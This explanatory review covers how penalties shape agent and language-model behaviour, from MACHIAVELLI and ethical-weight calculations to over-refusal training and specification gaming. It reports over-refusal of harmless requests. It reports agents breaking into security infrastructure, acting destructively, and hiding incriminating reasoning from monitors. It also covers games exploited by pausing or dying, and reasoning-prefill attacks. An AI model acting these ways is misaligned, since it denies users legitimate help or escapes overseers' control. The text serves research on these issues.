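In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger test in which the agent picks actions from a list instead of composing commands. Its 134 games contain more than 572,000 scenes and are labelled for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, killing and spying, as well as for gains in power and losses of wellbeing for other characters. Pan and colleagues trained some agents only for points. Others had an "artificial conscience", which lowered an action's value during training if a classifier judged it harmful.

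Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained both kinds of agent again on ten of the 30 test games. They also tried leaving the points-only agent as it was and steering it during play. They mixed its choice probabilities with those of a classifier that favours actions unlikely to involve one chosen kind of violation:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

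The weight α sets how much influence the classifier has. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations and power are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100 on both.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
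| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 90 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

An agent trained for points committed 62% more violations than one playing at random. Penalising the agent during training with an artificial conscience removed about nine tenths of this excess and lowered its score by 7%. Steering with α = 0.2 reached the same level of violations but lowered the score by 35%. One likely reason is that an agent penalised during training can look for other ways to score, while steering only diverts an already trained agent from the strategies it has learned.

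Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering outperforms the artificial conscience on ethical behaviour. Steering does reach lower violation totals, but only with a score close to that of random play. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because each steered agent avoided one kind of violation and the totals are averages across these agents.

Stronger steering generally had a larger effect on the violation it targeted. Killing fell from 162 without steering to 104 at α = 0.2 and 90 at α = 0.4, rose to 99 at α = 0.6, then fell to 74 at α = 0.8 and 50 at α = 1. This unevenness is unsurprising with only ten games, and the unsteered agent's killing score had a standard deviation of 190 across games. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing at α = 0.5 and α = 1 were not statistically significant.

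Even an agent that used the true labels to avoid one kind of violation at a time had a total of 82. In some scenes, every available action involves a violation, and others offer a choice between violations. Agents that were steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more than agents that were steered away from other violations, probably because the games present deceit as the milder alternative.

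Mujtaba and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, without training it on the games. It got 12.8% of the points and a violation score of 104. When they told it to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others, it got 12.4% of the points and a violation score of 97. The model played so close to random that these results are weak evidence of how a moral instruction would affect a capable player.

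### How well labels and classifiers track wrongdoing

An agent penalised for labelled acts learns to avoid those acts, which may not be the ones that are wrong. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* gives a rough idea of how much the classifier's mistakes matter. With the penalty fixed at 10, replacing the classifier with the games' labels lowered immorality from 1.90 to 0.13. The classifier had scored only 63% on a hard test of moral judgment, so more accurate judgments could still reduce immorality a great deal without a larger penalty.

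But the same labels were used to penalise the agent and to grade it, so the score of 0.13 can't show whether the labels are right. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) checked them by having five trained crowd workers judge each of a set of situations from the games. The workers considered 81% of the labelled situations morally relevant in context. The finer details of the labels, such as the degree of seriousness, matched their judgments less well. A designer who penalises a degree-3 act three times as heavily as a degree-1 act is therefore relying on the less reliable part of the labels.

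The classifiers in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* caught about 90% of violations on average, but they also flagged many harmless actions. We calculate from the figures Mujtaba and colleagues report that only about one in nine actions flagged as killing involved a killing, and about one in 16 flagged as stealing involved stealing. Violations are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces more false alarms than correct flags.

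They consider false alarms a minor problem because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious. The results partly support this. Agents fully steered by the classifier got 11.9% of the points, not much less than the 13.1% of agents that used the true labels. But classifier errors also led to more harm. Killing was at 50 with the classifier and 30 with the true labels, and deception was at 65 and 34. If the classifier flags most actions, its scores do little to steer the agent towards the harmless ones.

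Some of MACHIAVELLI's labels also look wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested how well a model called Jev could detect bad behaviour and found that the benchmark's annotations limited how well it could score. In one scene, the power label rates finding a quiet spot for a nap as worse than posing as a rich guest to get past a guest list. Jev gave a 97% probability that the deceptive option was worse. A penalty based on that label would push an agent towards the deception, and a heavier penalty would push it harder. These errors are separate from [harms that the labels leave out], which no penalty on labelled acts can address.

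### The ethical weight

The text-game researchers chose their penalties by hand. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to calculate a sufficient one for an environment whose workings the designer fully knows. They use three separate rewards. R₀ is for the agent's own task, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The agent trains on

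R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where w is the ethical weight. They call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on norms or on praise. The aim is to find a w large enough that every optimal policy is ethical and, among the ethical policies, does best at the task.

They prove that such a weight exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that an ethical policy exists. An unethical policy scores lower on the ethical rewards, so once w is large enough, its total score is lower than an ethical policy's. Only finitely many policies need checking, and the unethical policy that takes the largest w to rule out determines the weight needed. Requiring an ethical policy to exist excludes environments where an agent can do the most good only by breaking a norm.

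To find the threshold, their algorithm first collects the policies that are optimal for at least one value of w. It then picks out the ethical policy with the best task reward and compares it with each of the others in every state. The ethical policy is ahead when

w > (rival's task value − ethical policy's task value) / (ethical policy's ethical value − rival's ethical value)

The threshold is the largest of these ratios. The rule has the same form as the one for moving the delivery robot to a safer route, but uses the difference in ethical value instead of the difference in risk. It uses the actual task rewards, whereas the Minmax penalty has to work for any task rewards within a range.

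Their example is a small game in which two agents walk to their destinations and a piece of garbage blocks one agent's path. The blocked agent loses 1 per step and gets 20 at its destination. It also gets an ethical reward of −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent and +10 for pushing the garbage into a bin. The table gives the discounted values from the starting state.

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Optimal when w is |
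|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Push the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Throwing the garbage gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.4 in task value, so a penalty of just over 2.4 prevents it. This is far less than the reward of 20 for arriving, so the designer doesn't have to weight harm more heavily than success. A small penalty works because a throw is certain to hit the other agent. If only one throw in 100 hit, the expected ethical loss would be 0.1 and the ethical weight w would have to exceed 24.

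The final threshold of 0.7 comes from the reward for using the bin. The agent receives that reward several steps later, and discounting shrinks it from 10 to 2.4, so the weight must be larger to make up for the 1.68 of task value the agent loses by taking the detour. A designer who only wanted to prevent the harm could set the weight to 0.24. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.71, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to use the bin.

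The weight needed also depends on where the agent might start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation in which an agent may have to rescue someone. A weight of 0.53 was enough to guarantee ethical behaviour when every run began in the same state, but guaranteeing it from every state required a weight of 3.56. A weight calculated from the usual starting point may therefore be too small if something moves the agent to an unusual position.

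In the rescue task, training on a weighted sum had an advantage over the paper's own agent, which strictly ranked one duty above the other. The agent trained on the weighted sum learned that it could attend to other things first and still reach the person in time.

Calculating the weight requires the value of every competing policy, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) uses deep learning to approximate the method for several agents at once. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several ranked values. In its example, the behaviour the agent learned depended on the ranking of safety, achievement and comfort. The guarantee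 covers whatever ranking and rewards the designer supplies, so it can't correct a bad label.

### Defecting against a cooperator

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

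Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used this game to fine-tune a small language model with moral rewards. One reward, based on a rule, is −3 if the model defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move and 0 otherwise. Another is the two players' joint welfare, measured as the sum of their payoffs.

With the payoffs above, joint welfare is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating therefore adds 2 even when the opponent defects, so a model trained on joint welfare should keep cooperating with someone who exploits it. Under the rule, by contrast, the model gets 0 for either move after the opponent defects, so it may retaliate or forgive. If a designer adds the rule's penalty to the ordinary payoffs, the penalty only has to exceed the 1 point gained by defecting, so 3 is more than enough.

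The rule has a gap when the opponent plays tit for tat, copying the model's last move. If the model defects once and keeps defecting, the opponent soon defects too, and the rule no longer applies. The model receives at most a couple of penalties for permanently ending cooperation, while joint welfare stays 4 points lower in every later round. A rule about single acts can be easier to check than a measure of consequences, but it does not count damage that continues after the act.

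The moral rewards taught the model to cooperate, even after earlier training had made it play selfishly. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games and found that some of the learned strategies carried over. These tests matter because both rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, so the model's behaviour there doesn't show which principle, if any, it has learned. In a game where both players earn most by choosing "defect", defecting maximises joint welfare, but the rule still forbids it against a player who has just cooperated.

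The models also failed some tests in which the researchers swapped the tokens that stood for the two actions. This suggests that training had partly taught them to prefer a particular token, regardless of which action it stood for. A score for cooperation in the original game would not have revealed the problem.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) builds on this work but trains GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. The examples come from a formula with a moral weight κ, the weight an agent gives to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The agent gives the remaining weight, 1 − κ, to its own payoff. In the simple game above, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ, and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates once κ exceeds one third. The threshold is the same against a defector. As with the ethical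 weight, the moral part of the objective can change the agent's choice even when it counts for less than the agent's own payoff.

The threshold would differ with other payoffs, and language models' behaviour varies with much more than payoffs. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o mini played social dilemmas without moral training. In versions with no moral framing, its average morality score was 32.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. The paper attributes the wide spread in models' scores to the type of game, the opponent, the moral context and whether the model's survival was at risk.

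## Penalising harmful replies and actions in language models

A chat model can avoid every penalty for harmful replies by refusing any request that sounds risky. Some of those requests are harmless, and researchers call refusing them over-refusal. The size of the penalty for harm therefore also affects how many harmless requests the model refuses.

### Why refusal is the safe bet

Safety training typically uses a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a grader (usually another language model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

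Suppose people ask a model how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. 95% have lost their key and 5% want to steal the contents, but their wording doesn't reveal their intent. The model earns 1 for helping an honest owner, loses 30 for helping a thief, and earns 0 for refusing a thief. The table compares a scheme in which refusing an honest owner also earns 0 with one in which it loses 1.

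| Penalty for refusing an honest owner | Value of answering | Value of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | −0.55 | −0.95 | Answer |

Refusal has the same role here as abstention in question answering, and the tolerated risk follows from similar arithmetic. If a needless refusal loses c points, the model should answer when the chance of harm is below

(1 + c) / (1 + c + λ)

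With λ = 30, this is 3.2% if needless refusals carry no penalty and 6.25% if they carry a penalty of 1. Halving the penalty for harm to 15 without penalising needless refusals also gives 6.25%, so either change has the same effect on a model that maximises its expected reward.

Neither scheme makes the model better at telling thieves from honest owners. Out of 100 such requests, a model trained under the first scheme refuses 95 honest owners, and one trained under the second helps 5 thieves. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling the two groups apart, or it needs some reply other than a full answer or a refusal.

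### Rewarding compliance as well as safety

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest, a widely used set, includes the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The refusal rate on these prompts is hard to interpret without the rate of unsafe replies to harmful prompts, because a model that answers every prompt, including the harmful ones, never over-refuses.

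*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards both safety and compliance. On a harmful prompt, a safe reply earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 0. On a sensitive prompt, which sounds risky but is harmless, a safe reply earns 0.5 and answering the question earns another 1.0. The model therefore loses 1.5 for an unsafe reply to a harmful prompt and 1.0 for a needless refusal, so the penalty for harm is only 1.5 times as large. In the filing cabinet example, the expected reward would be about 1.43 for answering and 0.55 for refusing. A model that maximised expected reward would refuse only if the chance of harm exceeded 40%.

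The exact values, 1.5 and 1.0, probably matter less than they seem to. The training method is a variant of GRPO, which removes the effect of the gap's size when a group of replies has only two different scores. Most groups should have only two, because each prompt is either harmful or sensitive. The mix of prompts, about two harmful ones for every five sensitive ones, may therefore affect the balance more than the values do.

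The model can also use a tool to look up safety rules (107 in 21 categories), and it decides whether a request calls for a look-up. It first learns to imitate about 3,500 examples and then trains with the rewards. Each faulty look-up lowers the reward by 0.4, and a reply that invents a look-up gets a total reward of 0.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The safety column averages scores across five sets of harmful prompts. STAR-1, an earlier method, trains a model on examples of reasoning that cite safety rules.

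| Version of the model | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on four other harmless sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 77.9% | 41.9% | 5.2% |
| STAR-1 | 90.2% | 63.3% | 11.7% |
| Look-ups, after imitation | 96.0% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| Look-ups, after imitation and rewards | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The final model was much safer than the original, and its average refusal rate over all five sets of harmless prompts was the same, at 6.0%. Compared with the original model, refusals fell sharply on OR-Bench-Hard, which comes from the same benchmark as the sensitive training prompts, but more than doubled on the other four sets. The trained model still refused less than STAR-1 on those four, so the method reduced the unnecessary refusals that come with safety training but didn't eliminate them.

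The safety figures may also be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues used graders from the same family, Qwen3-Guard, to give the rewards and to judge the results. A model can learn to match the quirks of the grader that rewards it. They ran each of these tests only once, but models with 8 and 14 billion parameters had similar results.

The rewards alone did not produce this result. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the same prompts without the imitation stage or the look-ups, safety was more than 10 percentage points lower at all three model sizes.

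Another of their experiments shows that even a very small penalty can strongly affect behaviour. The model looked up rules too often, so they subtracted 0.1 for each look-up on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 training steps, it had stopped looking up rules for such prompts altogether. The same cancellation probably explains this, because a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 100 when otherwise perfect replies differ only in whether they used a look-up.

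Wang and colleagues instead gave more weight in training to the rarer behaviour in a group, whether that was looking up or not looking up. This kept look-ups stable and improved the model's mathematics and science scores compared with plain GRPO, but it did not improve the balance between safety and compliance. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO had a slightly higher safety score (99.1%) and a lower refusal rate (4.4%).

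### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

A model that reasons before it answers could use its reasoning to work out what an ambiguous request is asking for. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that open models rarely do this. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored how harmful the reasoning and the answer were. Most of the reasoning stayed safe throughout and never explored how the request might be carried out. When the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar suspect that reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made.

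The method rewards the model for exploring the harmful interpretation and then giving a safe answer. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harmfulness score. On a harmless prompt, the reward is the average of a general helpfulness score and a score from a judge that checks for refusals. Half of the training prompts were harmful and half were harmless.

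Adding the reasoning and answer rewards together for the whole reply didn't work. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so further training mostly made the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. When Kim and Kumar skipped replies whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. They solved the problem by applying the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer.

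They tested the safety of the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR-1.5B, with two automated attacks that used harmful prompts from HarmBench. They tested its compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous: XSTest, FalseReject and part of Fortress, which covers subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They then combined the safety and compliance rates into a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

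| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work | 0.909 |

The first three models used the same data and graders, so the gain over the answer-only model comes from rewarding the reasoning and not from a different balance between harm and refusal. But the combined score is a quadratic mean, which is a poor measure of balance because it favours models that do very well on one measure. A model that refused every request would get 100% for safety and 0% for compliance, and its combined score of 0.71 would be higher than the 0.70 of a model that got 70% on both. A combined score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures or 100% on one and 85% on the other.

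SEAR-1.5B was also harder to trick by tampering with its reasoning. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the reasoning with several harmful sentences from another model and let SEAR continue. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers had a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the answer-only model and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. On another set, the scores were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.677, in the same order. A drawback is that the method deliberately produces harmful reasoning, which a developer would have to keep away from users.

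### Would better weights be enough?

Models can refuse harmless requests even when their training data includes correct answers to such requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023 with 32 layers.

They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes using the model's internal state at a given layer. At layer 13, it ranked a random harmful prompt as more dangerous than a random lookalike 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At layer 29, close to the output, this fell to 68%. The model therefore represents the difference partway through and then partly loses it before producing a reply.

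They also studied gradients, the directions in which individual training examples push the model's parameters. Harmful examples all push in much the same direction, probably because the refusals they teach use similar words. When a harmless request looks harmful, that direction is closer to the push towards refusing it than to the push towards answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones too.

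Their remedy, GOAL, identifies the ten main directions that harmful examples share and removes them from the updates for harmless examples that resemble them. It also adds a training term that pushes the model's internal states for the two kinds of prompt apart. They compared GOAL with giving harmful examples less weight. The compliance figures in the table are averages over five sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, and the last column pools four further safety tests.

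| Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe on JailbreakBench | Safe on four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weight on harmful examples | 85.5% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Weight of 0.75 | 86.9% | 91% | 93.6% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 87.5% | 86% | 87.8% |
| Normal weight, shared directions removed | 87.4% | 95% | 98.1% |
| GOAL | 90.9% | 96% | 98.6% |

Halving the weight raised compliance by 2 points but lowered safety by about 10. In these tests, changing the weight mainly traded one kind of error, over-refusal or unsafe replies, for the other, as it does with the filing cabinet. Removing the shared directions, which changed how the model learned, raised compliance by nearly as much with almost no loss of safety.

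A different choice of weights might still solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried only two lower weights, on one model, which they trained to imitate example replies rather than with rewards. They didn't try raising the weight on only the harmless lookalikes, which made up 100 of the 500 training examples. They prove that a training step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse a lookalike, but only if the overlap in the shared directions outweighs everything else. The proof covers only that step, and a strong enough push from training on the lookalikes themselves could cancel its effect.

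The problem was also much smaller in a newer model. After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B already answered about 94% of the harmless prompts and stayed safe on at least 98% of the harmful ones. GOAL raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 points for the Llama model. Weights can't help where a model treats a harmful and a harmless request as identical, but the overlap here was only partial, and it probably limits the weights more in some models than in others.

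### Scoring the content of the reply

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give the model a third option besides answering fully or refusing. They argue that training a model to refuse certain requests makes it focus too much on the user's apparent intent. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse such requests, for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered a neutrally worded question but refused a more suspiciously worded one that asked for the same information.

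Safe-completions judge what the reply contains. One grader gives it a safety score s, which is 1 if it follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline case. Another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

r = h × s

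The table applies the rule to four possible replies to a request that would be dangerous to answer in full. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General advice without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same advice with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

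The most dangerous reply scores 0, only slightly less than a bare refusal. The rule still discourages it because a safe and useful reply could have earned 0.6, so no large negative score is needed. The rule also has no separate weight on safety, unlike Safe RLHF, which learns during training how heavily to penalise harm.

Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. The formula is less strict, because in the last row extra helpfulness more than makes up for a mild violation. It is also lenient towards uncertain risks. A full answer with probability p of being a severe violation earns 1 − p on average, which is more than the general advice earns if p is below 40%. The method therefore relies on the model predicting fairly accurately what the policy allows. This is easier than guessing a stranger's intentions, because the policy is written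 down and the model controls what it writes.

Before this stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with an explanation. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. It must still refuse a user who openly says they want to hurt someone.

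Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions but differed in many other ways. Automated graders scored replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

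Human reviewers then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

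These results come from OpenAI itself and are weaker evidence about over-refusal than the helpfulness figures suggest. In the controlled test, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on the graders' four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers safety information or suitable alternatives scores 2 or 3, so this gain comes largely from more useful ways of declining. Yuan and colleagues call the gains small but significant on harmless prompts and those with unclear intent, where over-refusal occurs. More recent work also tries to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's decision about what to refuse and changes only how it refuses, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

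### Agents that exceed their instructions

A model that runs commands and uses other software can do harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting files or bypassing a security check. Developers have begun to report how often their models do this, but they describe the rewards in much less detail than the studies above do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour to several lines of work, including changes in its earliest training and "more careful and consistent grading" during reinforcement learning. It also mentions special attention to respecting security restrictions and staying within the authorised scope of a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists grading among the improvements. OpenAI does not say in either document which actions lost reward or how much.

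OpenAI reports these changes from its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In a test with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did. Both ran without their usual cyber safeguards.
- In another test, an automatic reviewer had just blocked the agent's command. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.
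- In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.
- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for Sol.

OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work.

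All of these figures come from OpenAI, and they can't be used to isolate the effect of the grading because the two models differ in many ways. An agent also passes the reviewer test if it either looks for a safer alternative or gives up, so one that stopped work at every obstacle would get a perfect score. The decoy test is more informative because OpenAI says Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning might miss more, which could also explain the drop in flags.

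Anthropic has reported a similar improvement. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of certain coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests, the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response, which can make bad behaviour more likely. The figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether Anthropic penalised destructive actions or changed something else.

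Agents can also be too cautious. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cybersecurity defence, and it expects this to happen more often at launch than it ultimately intends. It attributes these interruptions to monitoring of the model, not to penalties in training, and gives no figure for how often they happen. It also says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

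## How a penalty changes behaviour it was not aimed at

Doing less harm is only one way for an agent to avoid a penalty. The agent may also leave the situation where the penalty applies, switch to a harm that has no penalty, or escape detection. If all harms carry the same penalty, the agent has no reason to choose the mildest one.

### Leaving the game

In 2013 a programmer built a system that plays Nintendo games. It uses a short recording of a human player to work out which numbers in the game's memory tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and cleared no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

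Nobody had written a penalty for losing at Tetris. The program avoided losing only because it scored worse than pausing. In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames when it was down to its last life, kept searching during the pause, and then resumed with a plan that killed three monsters. In Tetris, its earlier moves had left it with no plan that scored better than staying paused.

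A heavier penalty for losing would make such a program pause sooner. Suppose each piece earns 1, losing subtracts L, a paused game earns nothing, and the risk of losing on the next piece rises as the stack grows. Placing one more piece and then pausing is worth 1 − pL, where p is that risk, so the program pauses once p exceeds 1/L. If L is 10, it pauses once the risk exceeds 10%, and if L is 100, once it exceeds 1%.

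The designer could penalise each paused step, but this prevents endless pausing only if L is small enough. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, pausing forever gives a total reward of −10. When the next piece is certain to end the game, placing it gives 1 − L, so the program accepts the loss if L is below 11 and pauses if L is above 11. If the designer later raises L above 11 to be safe, the program will start pausing again. Disabling the pause button works for any value of L.

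An agent may also end a life early because doing so earns it more reward. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases a bird that collects seed. Agents in this game often learn to die at a precise moment on level 1. They then repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. This agent gains by dying, unlike the planner that gambled near ruin, which could only postpone its catastrophe.

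A penalty larger than the extra points removes the incentive to die for them. Saunders and colleagues gave one agent a penalty for dying on level 1 that was larger than the best score their agents had reached, so dying could never bring a net gain. This agent died far less often than one without the penalty, but its death rate didn't appear to be approaching zero. At random times it got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and incur large penalties.

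Those deaths can't have been a way to score. Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause of similar failures in Pong, where they had declared the bottom of the screen off limits. An agent that always took its preferred action tried to enter that zone 0.079 times per game while it was learning, but it never tried after they switched learning off. This strongly suggests that it kept forgetting the danger, as in the earlier cliff example. So a penalty can be large enough to make an escape pointless and still fail to prevent it.

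### Unlisted harms and inverse reward design

If a reward function omits a harm, it gives the agent no reason to avoid that harm. A heavier penalty on a listed harm can then increase the total damage. Suppose the delivery robot can use the hallway, which is worth 10 and has a 2% chance of breaking the vase, or cut through the study, which is worth 7 and has a 10% chance of knocking over a laptop. The laptop is worth 500, but the designer forgot to include it in the reward function.

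| Penalty for the vase | Hallway | Study | Route taken | Actual damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4 | 7 | Hallway | 1.6 |
| 240 | 5.2 | 7 | Study | 50 |

Tripling the penalty protects the vase completely but makes the average damage about 30 times as large. The designer could add the laptop to the list of penalised items, but the next house will contain other objects that are not on it.

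Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the agent should treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as its definition. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that travels to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises the function may drive straight in.

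The robot can do better if it knows which maps Alice tested her function on. Those maps contained no lava, so a function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. Her function is therefore no evidence of whether she minds the robot crossing lava. If the maps had contained lava and Alice had watched the robot cross it, her giving lava a value of zero would have been good evidence that she didn't mind.

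Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a rule of inference. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the training environment:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

The parameter β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true function. The calculation has to compare the behaviour with what other written functions would have produced, because otherwise it would favour any true function that gives high rewards to everything. That comparison takes too much computation to do exactly, so the method approximates it. One approximation treats the written function as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

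Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the detour takes 8. The robot treats −20, 0 and +20 as equally likely values for a lava square.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −34 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 46 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |

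The direct route is still better on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Their main method takes the worst plausible value for each square separately. This proved more robust than judging the whole route by a single reward function, because a limited sample of functions may not include one that is bad on every kind of terrain at once.

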